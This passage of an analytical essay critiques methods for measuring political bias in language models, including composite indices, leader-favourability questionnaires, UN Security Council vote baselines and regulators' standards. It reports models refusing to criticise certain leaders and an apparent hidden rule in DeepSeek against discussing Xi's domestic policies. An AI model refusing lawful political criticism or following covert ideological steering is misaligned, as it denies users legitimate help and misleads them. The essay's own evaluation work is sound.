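The index ranked 20 conversational models from least to most biased. Google's small Gemma 1.1 2B came first, followed by xAI's Grok Beta and Mistral 7B. GPT-4o came 17th, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro took the last two places. Rozado published the ranks without the index values, so the gap between adjacent models could be large or trivial.

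A model can have a good rank and still treat leaders unevenly. Suppose a model is much harsher than other models about right-wing politicians, so its z-score on sentiment is -2, but it scores +0.7 on each of the other three tests. The mean of the four scores is +0.03, which makes its index almost average.

The four tests are also not fully independent. The phrase count, the policy labels and the sentiment scores all come from the same set of model-written texts, and GPT-4o mini judged both policy and sentiment. If the prompts or the judge favoured the left, the error would affect several components at once.

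All four of Rozado's tests placed his two deliberately slanted models, LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT, on the expected sides, and he reports that two other formulas for the phrase count gave similar results. But the tests disagree about base models, which score near the centre on the questionnaires and mildly to the left on the other three tests. Rozado suggests that the base models' incoherent answers may explain this, and he acknowledges that a different mixture of tests might produce a different ranking.

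### An index that ignores direction

Chen (2025), in *Measuring Algorithmic Partisanship via Zero-Shot Classification and Its Implications on Political Discourse*, built an index from 300 questions about international politics, which he put to six models. Four small language models, each specialised in one task, scored every response. The formula is:

*bias = 0.45 × (P ÷ √2) + 0.25 × (1 − T) + 0.25 × |S| + 0.05 × (1 − O)*

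- P is partisanship, the distance from the centre of a chart with a left-right axis and a libertarian-authoritarian axis. Each axis runs from -1 to +1, so P can't exceed √2.
- T is topicality, or how closely the response matches the question, from 0 to 1.
- S is sentiment, from -1 to +1. The vertical bars remove the minus sign.
- O is objectivity, from 0 to 1.

The table shows roughly how much each component adds to a model's index, calculated from the paper's averages. For DeepSeek Chat, the contribution of topicality is the published index minus the other three contributions.

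| Model | Partisanship | Topicality | Sentiment | Objectivity | Published index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.164 | 0.101 | 0.070 | 0.024 | 0.359 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 0.146 | 0.069 | 0.029 | 0.018 | 0.262 |
| DeepSeek Distilled Llama | 0.128 | 0.052 | 0.048 | 0.019 | 0.246 |
| Claude Opus | 0.109 | 0.053 | 0.060 | 0.016 | 0.238 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.111 | 0.066 | 0.029 | 0.020 | 0.225 |
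| Claude Sonnet | 0.107 | 0.051 | 0.028 | 0.022 | 0.208 |

Because the formula uses the absolute value of sentiment, praise and hostility count equally. A text adds 0.25 × 0.8, or 0.20, to the index whether it glorifies Telek with a sentiment of +0.8 or vilifies him with a sentiment of -0.8. A model that always praises Telek and attacks his neighbour gets the same index as one that does the reverse, or one that praises them both.

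This also happens in the real data. With the sign kept, DeepSeek-R1 has the most positive average sentiment (+0.236) and Claude Opus the most negative (-0.172). Chen attributes R1's score to stock nationalistic replies about China, and Opus's mainly to cautious responses when it lacked information. In the index, R1's nationalistic replies add 0.070 to its score, and Opus's cautious responses add 0.060 to its own.

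There is a good reason for removing the sign, which is that praise for one leader would otherwise cancel out attacks on another. An index of favouritism could avoid the cancelling by comparing the leaders first and removing the sign afterwards:

*favouritism = |sentiment toward Telek − sentiment toward his neighbour|*

This would give zero to a model that praises both leaders equally. It would also need a scorer that rates the attitude toward each leader, whereas Chen's rates the whole text.

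DeepSeek-R1 has the highest figure in every column of the table, so it would rank as the most biased with any set of weights. Claude Opus's rank does depend on the weights, since without the sentiment component its total would fall to about 0.18, level with Claude Sonnet and below o1. Chen concedes that the choice of weights is subjective.

His treatment of refusals matters even more. He gave topicality a weight of 25% partly so that stock refusals would count, but then left them out of the index. DeepSeek Chat answered only 38 of the 300 questions, and its index of 0.262 is based only on those 38 answers. With the refusals included, its average topicality is 0.137. Using that figure in the formula, with the other components unchanged, gives an index of about 0.41, and DeepSeek Chat would replace R1 as the most biased model.

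### Do the components measure one thing?

A favourability index is usually meant to measure a single disposition that influences all its components. If there is such a disposition, a model that scores high on one component should tend to score high on the others. Some other indices don't need their components to be related in this way. For example, the cost of a basket of groceries is meaningful even if bread and milk prices move independently, because the basket defines what the index measures.

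Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran three tests on the same models and reported them separately. Their figures make it possible to check whether the tests would belong in one index. The table ranks the models on each test in English, with 1 as the most favourable to authoritarianism:

| Model | Agreement with authoritarian statements (F-scale) | Smallest lead for democratic leaders (FavScore) | Largest authoritarian share of political role models |
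|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Ministral-8B | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8 | 3 | 3 |

Llama ranks near the top on all three tests, but the other models' ranks vary widely. Grok agrees with authoritarian statements more than most models do, yet it favours democratic leaders by the widest margin. A rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree, with 1 for identical orders, 0 for no relationship and -1 for opposite orders. It is -0.38 between the F-scale and FavScore, -0.17 between the F-scale and role models, and +0.26 between FavScore and role models. With only eight models, none of these correlations is distinguishable from zero. They don't support adding the three tests together, although all three may be sound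 measures of different things.

Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, found a similar mismatch in Switzerland. He gave models a questionnaire that Swiss voters use to find like-minded candidates, then had them vote on 48 real referendums. On the questionnaire, they agreed most with left-wing parties, but in the referendums most of them agreed more with the centre and centre-right. The rank correlation between models' positions on the two tests was -0.25. Only eight models gave usable results on both, so a moderate positive relationship is still possible. But averaging the two tests would give many models a position that matches neither their questionnaire answers nor their votes.

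Even one questionnaire may not measure a single disposition. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared how mixed the votes of models, American legislators and Supreme Court justices were. Its figures imply that a typical legislator sides with their own party about 95% of the time. A typical model splits its votes between the parties roughly 79% to 21% on bills and 55% to 45% on court cases. A model with such mixed positions can have a moderate average without holding a moderate view on any issue.

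Differences between methods can also lower agreement. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) scored the same human authors' political lean with word lists and with a language model, and the two sets of scores agreed only modestly. The word lists scored only about 14% of the authors, those who used openly partisan vocabulary. Rozado's phrase count and judge labels could differ for similar reasons.

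### When agreement is misleading

Researchers often summarise the agreement between questions with Cronbach's alpha. In its standardised form, it depends on the number of questions, k, and their average correlation, r:

*alpha = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)*

A long questionnaire can have a high alpha even if its questions have little in common. For example, if 39 questions have an average correlation of only 0.1, alpha is 3.9 ÷ 4.8, or 0.81, which many researchers would accept as good.

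Answers to different questions can also correlate because some models approve readily and others rarely do, whatever the questions are about. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) found that this habit largely explains why models' answers to psychological questionnaires look consistent. The consistency depended almost entirely on how well a questionnaire separated the trait from the habit. Researchers can separate the two by reversing some of the questions.

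FavScore has little protection against this, because a positive answer is favourable on 37 of its 39 questions. A high correlation between its categories would be more convincing if about half the questions were reversed, for example by asking whether Telek breaks promises.

Barmettler's referendums show how strong a habit of saying no can be. Grok voted no on 45 of the 48 proposals, rejecting 91% of the progressive ones and 94% of the conservative ones. Testing it only on progressive proposals would have made it look conservative.

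### What averaging can fix

Despite these problems, there is a good case for combining tests. Every test has some random error, and averaging reduces it. If k tests each have an error of typical size σ, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the error of the average is:

*σ × √[(1 + (k − 1) × ρ) ÷ k]*

Suppose four tests each have a typical error of 0.2. Averaging them reduces the error to 0.10 if their errors are independent, but only to 0.16 if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because the tests share a judge.

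Averaging also limits the damage from one flawed test. If a biased judge shifts one of four equally weighted tests by 0.4, the index shifts by only 0.1. A researcher who relied on that test alone would be wrong by the full 0.4. Debevc and colleagues similarly argue for averaging over many versions of a single test. They conclude that one run of the Political Compass Test gives an unreliable estimate of a model's position, and that averaging over a broad sample of wordings and settings makes the estimate stable at a reasonable cost.

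These benefits depend on the tests measuring the same thing and having different flaws. The OECD therefore recommends examining how the components relate to each other, and testing whether the results survive other choices of components, scales and weights. An index also needs a margin of error, especially if it ranks models. The three indices report few of these checks:

| Check | FavScore | Rozado | Chen |
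|---|---|---|---|
| Separate results for the components | Not by category | Yes | Yes |
| Correlations between components | No | No, only whether they lean the same way | No |
| Results with other weights | No | No | No |
| Margin of error for the total | For individual leaders | No | No, only the spread of responses |

On Chen's index, responses from DeepSeek-R1 varied the most, with a standard deviation of 0.168. Over about 300 responses, this gives a margin of error of roughly 0.02 either way, far less than R1's lead of 0.10 over the next model. If DeepSeek Chat's 38 answers varied as much, its margin would be about 0.05, so its second place would not be secure.

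## Which leaders are compared, and against what standard

Every result so far depends on which leaders were compared. A model could show a large gap in favourability between democrats and autocrats on one list and almost none on another. Researchers also need a standard of comparison, because a gap alone doesn't show bias.

### Six leaders, 197 states or ten jurisdictions

Chang and colleagues asked about six famous leaders from five countries. That is enough to test whether DeepSeek rates Xi Jinping higher than GPT-4o does, but too few to show how models treat autocrats in general. V-Dem classifies both Ukraine and Russia as electoral autocracies, so Volodymyr Zelenskyy would be grouped with Vladimir Putin. Suppose a model rates Xi 2.5, Putin 1.5 and Zelenskyy 4 on the five-point scale. The autocrats average 2.0 without Zelenskyy and 2.7 with him, so one debatable classification changes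 the result by two thirds of a point.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues largely avoid this problem by covering 197 states. Their printed list has only 196 names (Palestine seems to be missing), of which 88 count as democratic and 86 as authoritarian. With groups this large, changing one leader's label has little effect on the result. If GPT-4o gave Zelenskyy +0.5, moving him to the democratic group would widen its gap by only about 0.01.

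Of the 86 leaders in the authoritarian group, 57 run electoral autocracies, which hold multiparty elections that V-Dem considers not free or fair enough. Narendra Modi of India and the prime minister of Mauritius are therefore in the same group as Kim Jong Un. Separate averages for the four regime types would show whether scores rise steadily with democracy or whether a few closed dictatorships account for most of the gap.

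The Oversight Board chose its ten jurisdictions by their defamation laws and by evidence of active enforcement, using Freedom House's scores for free expression as a guide to enforcement. Defamation is a crime in 160 countries, so law alone would not have separated the jurisdictions well. Considering enforcement also allowed the Board to include monarchies in both groups.

Even with only ten jurisdictions, the difference in refusal rates between the restrictive and permissive groups is unlikely to be chance. The five restrictive jurisdictions ranked first to fourth and sixth for how often models refused to criticise their authorities. Only one of the 252 ways to split the ten into two groups of five would have separated high and low refusal rates more cleanly. But in this sample, restrictive speech laws overlap with lower national income as well as with general repression. Saudi Arabia is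 the only restrictive jurisdiction that the World Bank classes as high-income, along with all five permissive ones.

Rozado grouped Western leaders by political alignment, using labels from Wikipedia. These labels mean different things in different countries. A European conservative who supports public healthcare and an American Republican who opposes it both count as right-wing.

### Wealth, war and region

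Larger samples have the same problem with overlapping causes. On FavScore's list, every European Union country except Hungary is democratic, and every Gulf monarchy is authoritarian. The authoritarian group also includes Sudan, Yemen, Myanmar and Somalia, which are all affected by armed conflict.

Some of FavScore's questions are partly about a country's circumstances. For example, one asks whether the economic situation will improve over the next twelve months under the leader. A model that answers "disapprove" for Sudan may just be making a sensible forecast about a country at war.

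With 174 leaders, researchers could estimate the effect of regime type separately from these other influences:

*score = a + b × democracy + c × income + d × war + e × region + f × years in office + g × fame + error*

Here b is the difference between a democratic and an authoritarian leader who are alike in every other listed respect. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues report only unadjusted results for the groups. The same calculation would not work with the Board's ten jurisdictions, because there would be nearly as many influences to estimate as jurisdictions.

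Adjusting the gap doesn't necessarily make it fairer. A country may be poor because its leader has governed badly for thirty years, and adjusting for income would excuse him for that. The adjusted gap shows whether models respond to regime type itself, while the unadjusted gap shows how they treat actual democratic and authoritarian leaders.

### Fame and time in office

Training data contains far more text about Xi than about the president of São Tomé and Príncipe, but FavScore gives both leaders the same weight. Equal weighting suits a study of regime types, but it is less suitable for estimating what users encounter, because they probably ask mostly about a few famous leaders.

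Suppose the gap between democrats and autocrats is 0.40 among 20 famous leaders and 0.12 among 155 obscure ones, with a similar mix of regimes in both sets. Counting every leader equally gives a gap of about 0.15. If 80% of users' questions are about the famous leaders, weighting by those questions gives a gap of about 0.34.

The Oversight Board tried to reduce the effect of fame by naming each country's high office in some prompts ("the King") and a person in others. But it didn't compare refusal rates for the two kinds of prompt. If models refuse to criticise "the President of China" as often as they refuse to criticise Xi by name, his fame probably doesn't explain the refusals.

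Time in office is harder to separate from regime type, because democracies change leaders more often. Teodoro Obiang has ruled Equatorial Guinea since 1979 and Paul Biya has ruled Cameroon since 1982, so models have decades of reports to draw on. Most of the newcomers on FavScore's list lead democracies. Mark Carney in Canada and Ahmed al-Sharaa in Syria both took office after the date of the GPT-4o version that graded them.

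Differences in time in office could widen or narrow the gap between democrats and autocrats. A new leader has had less time to disappoint people, which could raise their score, but a model may give a cautious "disapprove" when the leader is unfamiliar. Comparing democrats and autocrats with similar lengths of service would help to settle the question.

### Who was actually in office

FavScore's rule was to pick whichever leader in a country had more executive authority, using Wikipedia and the CIA's list of world leaders. The names reflect who was in power in April 2025, and the models answered between 8 and 17 May. Several entries are doubtful or were already out of date:

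| Country | Name on the list | Who held power |
|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | President Mohammed Shahabuddin | Muhammad Yunus had led the interim government since August 2024 |
| Taiwan | Premier Cho Jung-tai | President Lai Ching-te, who appoints the premier |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | Christian Schmidt | Schmidt is an international envoy who can impose laws, not a national leader |
| Germany | Olaf Scholz | Friedrich Merz replaced him on 6 May 2025 |
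| South Korea | Han Duck-soo | He resigned as acting president on 1 May 2025 |
| Trinidad and Tobago | Stuart Young | Kamla Persad-Bissessar replaced him on 1 May 2025 |
| Vatican City | Pope Francis | He died on 21 April 2025 |

The clearest mistake is the choice of Shahabuddin for Bangladesh, where the presidency is largely ceremonial. Yunus, who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2006, might well have scored much higher. Schmidt arguably fits the rule, because his power to impose laws exceeds that of any Bosnian politician, but few people would call him Bosnia's leader.

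These entries hardly affect the comparison between regimes. Five of them are in the democratic group, and if each score were wrong by 0.5 in the same direction, the group's average would shift by less than 0.03, while the smallest gap in English is 0.14. The errors matter much more for anyone who looks up a single country on the paper's world maps.

The Oversight Board named Shigeru Ishiba as Japan's leader in queries it ran in March 2026, although Sanae Takaichi had replaced him in October 2025. It also named Gabriel Boric, whose term as president of Chile ended on 11 March. The Board's report calls them "then-Prime Minister" and "then-President", which doesn't make clear that Ishiba had already left office.

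A former leader's name may suit older models. Six of the Board's ten models date from before Takaichi took office, so they could have associated the job with Ishiba more easily than with her. Even Ishiba was too recent for some models. Llama 4 Maverick's training data ends in August 2024, two months before he became prime minister. When it discouraged protest against him, it cited a lack of information about why anyone would protest.

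Readers can't use the Board's appendix to check what each model could have known, because several of the release dates it lists are impossible. For example, it lists October 2024 for a Claude Sonnet model whose version label is dated September 2025. A safer design would include the leader's office and the date in the prompt and report results separately for leaders who took office after a model's training data ends.

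Even with perfect records, two studies can choose different people for the same country. FavScore and the Board differ on four of the Board's ten jurisdictions. For Thailand, FavScore has the prime minister, Paetongtarn Shinawatra, while the Board named King Vajiralongkorn, whom a strict law protects from insult. A model could criticise the prime minister freely and refuse to criticise the king, so the result for Thailand's leader can depend on which of them a study chooses.

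### Five standards for one pair of leaders

"Bias" can mean a departure from how the world is or from how it ought to be. Choi, Choi and Jang (2026) point out in *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* that this choice changes what counts as an unbiased answer. An ideal of equal treatment sets the same baseline for every country or leader, while a standard based on reality requires a separate baseline for each.

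Suppose a model gives President Telek of Marenia a FavScore of -0.20 and the elected leader of the neighbouring country +0.10, a lead of 0.30 for the neighbour. Telek has the approval of 70% of people in Marenia and 30% of people abroad. His neighbour has 45% both at home and abroad. Human-rights experts give Telek 2 out of 10 and his neighbour 8. The table converts these figures to FavScore's scale, so that 50% approval or 5 out of 10 becomes zero:

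| Standard | Telek | Neighbour | Neighbour's fair lead | Verdict on the model's lead of 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 0 | 0 | 0 | Biased against Telek |
| Opinion at home | +0.40 | -0.10 | -0.50 | Strongly biased against Telek |
| Opinion abroad | -0.40 | -0.10 | +0.30 | Fair |
| Human-rights experts | -0.60 | +0.60 | +1.20 | Biased in favour of Telek |

The model's answers are the same in every row, but someone who wants to call the model hostile to Telek, too favourable to him or perfectly fair can find a standard that supports the claim.

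The simplest standard is equal scores, which makes sense when the facts are the same. In a name swap, for instance, a budget speech should get the same grade for clarity whichever leader is named as the speaker. This standard works poorly for overall approval, because it would require two leaders with very different records to get the same score.

**Public opinion** is a natural standard for a questionnaire built from opinion polls, but someone has to choose which country's public to use. Telek is popular in Marenia and unpopular abroad, and polls may exaggerate his popularity at home because insulting him is a crime there. Comparable polls also cover few leaders. Pew Research Center regularly asks people in many countries how much confidence they have in leaders such as Xi, Putin and Macron, but it doesn't ask about most of the leaders on FavScore's list. A model that matched a poll exactly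 would also repeat any mistakes the public had made.

**Expert assessments** are available for nearly every country. By this standard, the lead that all eight models gave democratic leaders in English is at least in the right direction. However, a human-rights score leaves out other parts of a leader's record, such as schools and jobs. The conversion in the table is also arbitrary, since nothing makes 8 out of 10 for human rights equivalent to a FavScore of +0.60. The experts' ranking of leaders is easier to defend than the size of the gap between their scores, but if only the ranking counts, a lead of any size for the neighbour is fair.

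Accuracy needs a different test, because no fact settles whether Telek is likeable. Researchers could ask 20 factual questions about each leader, such as how much the economy grew or how many journalists went to prison. Suppose the model gets two wrong for each leader, and its errors all flatter Telek but make his neighbour look worse. The model is then biased in his favour, even though it is equally accurate about both and rates him lower.

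**Equal help** is a standard for how a model treats its users. Researchers would ask for a leaflet praising Telek and one criticising him, do the same for his neighbour, and compare the quality of all four, without having to decide who governs better. The Oversight Board's flyer and limerick requests cover only half of this test, because they all asked for criticism. A model that refuses to criticise Telek may be protecting him, or it may be avoiding all campaign material about Marenia. Researchers could tell which by also asking it to praise him.

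### A baseline built from UN votes

The benchmark by Choi and colleagues has an explicit unbiased baseline for each of its tests. It covers countries instead of leaders and uses 722 records from the UN Security Council, including resolution texts, votes and meeting minutes. The researchers ran five tests on small models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba. They focused on the Council's five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) because other countries serve only two-year terms and take part in far fewer votes.

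The most convincing test uses a country's real votes as its baseline. The model votes on 66 rejected draft resolutions as that country's representative. The country's score rises by 1 each time the model votes for a draft the country voted against, and falls by 1 for the opposite mistake. Mistakes involving an abstention count as half, and a perfect simulation scores zero.

| Country | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.3 | Mistral Small | Qwen3 |
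|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | -30.0 | +9.2 | +4.0 | +7.0 |
| France | +17.2 | +19.0 | +17.0 | +13.5 |
| Russia | -30.0 | +1.8 | -4.8 | +1.5 |
| United Kingdom | +20.2 | +21.3 | +19.8 | +13.2 |
| United States | +16.0 | +21.0 | +24.5 | +22.3 |

All four models made the three Western permanent members more supportive than they really were. GPT-4o mini made China and Russia much more hostile, but the other models did not. Some of the extra Western support may come from a general expectation that countries vote yes. In a further check on ten countries that had held temporary seats, 38 of the 40 scores were positive, at up to 0.24 points per draft, compared with 0.20 to 0.37 for the Western permanent members.

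Other tests ask for opinions, which have no correct answer to compare with. In one, the model ranks the five countries by their contribution to topics such as human rights, or by who is the worst actor. Choi and colleagues left out expert opinion because experts disagree, and built a "pseudo" baseline from votes on the rejected drafts. Each vote adds to a country's score on a topic:

*contribution = relevance of the draft × value of the vote × adjustment*

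A language model judges how relevant each draft is to a topic. A yes vote scores +0.5, an abstention 0 and a no vote −1. The adjustment depends on s, the share of drafts on the topic that the country helped to write. The adjustment is 1 − s for a yes vote, because a country may support its own proposals out of self-interest, and s for a no vote.

This adjustment has a large side effect, because the baseline favours countries that help to write few drafts. On a draft with a relevance of 0.4, a country that helps to write 10% of drafts gains 0.18 (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.9) for a yes and loses only 0.04 (0.4 × 1 × 0.1) for a no, so a single yes makes up for voting no on four such drafts. A country that helps to write 60% of drafts gains 0.08 for a yes and loses 0.24 for a no.

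The baseline is hard to accept as a description of reality because it puts China first on six of the seven topics, including human rights, where the United States comes last. A model that ranks France above China on human rights therefore counts as biased against China. A government's vote for a draft about human rights in another country is poor evidence of how it treats people at home.

The baseline also makes some results almost inevitable. A country in first place can't move up, so any disagreement with the baseline about its rank counts as bias against it. A model that ranked the five countries at random would look biased against China on about 5.2 of the seven topics and biased towards the United States on about 4.8. The real models averaged 6.75 topics for both countries. This is more than chance would produce, but random ranking alone would account for most of the apparent bias.

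Another test falsely tells the model that a permanent member vetoed a resolution the Council adopted, and asks which member was responsible. Mistral Small named Russia about 89% of the time. Choi and colleagues treat every such answer as bias, since nobody voted against these resolutions. But the model has to name a member, and Russia, including its time as the Soviet Union, has cast the most vetoes. The researchers define bias as a departure from a country's actual characteristics, so by that definition the fair baseline would be how often each member uses its veto.

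Choi and colleagues conclude from the five tests that models lean against China and Russia and towards the Western members. The simulated votes are better evidence of the lean towards the Western members than of the lean against China and Russia.

Even this kind of baseline is unavailable for individual leaders. Security Council members vote on the same drafts, and their records continue when governments change, but Telek and his neighbour have never had to decide the same list of questions. One may have faced a war and the other a pension reform, and a leader who took office last month has hardly any record. UN votes during a leader's term would be a partial substitute, but they cover only foreign policy and often continue a predecessor's positions.

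### What companies and regulators expect

Developers mostly aim for equal help and balanced answers. Anthropic, as quoted by the Oversight Board, says it works to "train Claude to be politically even-handed". Its published test gives Claude matching requests from the American left and right and checks whether both sides get equally good responses. OpenAI's test also penalises a model for presenting political opinions as its own. These standards suit rivals who compete in the same elections and are harder to apply to Telek, whose opponents may be in prison. A developer could still check whether his supporters and critics get equally good help.

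The US Federal Trade Commission's proposed standard is what consumers reasonably expect. The FTC (2026) announced in July that companies might be deceiving people if they distort a model's answers to serve undisclosed ideological aims. The draft says consumers expect "truthful and accurate outputs", according to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*. *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), reprinted by Compliance Alliance, explains that a company might avoid the problem by being honest about what its model is for.

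This standard is about what the company did, so a favourability score can't show a violation. Telek's low rating would be deceptive if the developer had secretly steered the model against him, but not if the model had learned it from newspapers. A hidden rule against discussing Xi's domestic policies, which DeepSeek's reasoning seemed to reveal in the Harvard study, would be closer to what the FTC describes. Calvert points out that all but one of the FTC's examples are hypothetical.

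The EFF (2026), an American digital-rights group, objects to accuracy as a standard. It argues that neither a language model as a whole nor a search engine's algorithm can be called accurate, because "there is no single correct output". This is a strong objection to demanding an accurate rating of Telek, but a much weaker one to checking a single fact, such as whether he won the last election.

The Oversight Board starts from the right to free expression in Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The UN committee that interprets this treaty considers laws against criticising the authorities incompatible with it. Under this standard, a model should help people with lawful political speech. A model that refused every request to criticise any leader would fail, even though it treated all leaders equally. A model that rated one leader far above another could still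 meet the standard if it helped the critics of both.

### Is neutrality toward autocrats a slant?

Some people don't think a model should be neutral between democrats and autocrats. If a chatbot gives equal space to Telek's case for jailing journalists and the journalists' case against it, it may make the policy look like a matter of ordinary disagreement. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues want AI that is better aligned with "diverse and democratic human values", rather than neutral between the two systems. They worry that naming dictators as role models could legitimise them, especially in education.

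The argument is persuasive for documented facts. A biography that mentions the jailed journalists is more accurate than one that omits them for the sake of balance. The argument is less persuasive as a reason to mark down every leader in a category, because the categories are disputed and broad. A model that disfavoured all the leaders on the authoritarian side of FavScore's list would disfavour Zelenskyy and Modi along with Kim Jong Un. It would also rate their healthcare and education policies by how they came to power.

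A model can describe what a leader has done and let users draw their own conclusions, but FavScore's forced choice doesn't allow that. The test therefore can't distinguish a model that is biased against Telek from one that treats any leader less favourably for jailing journalists.
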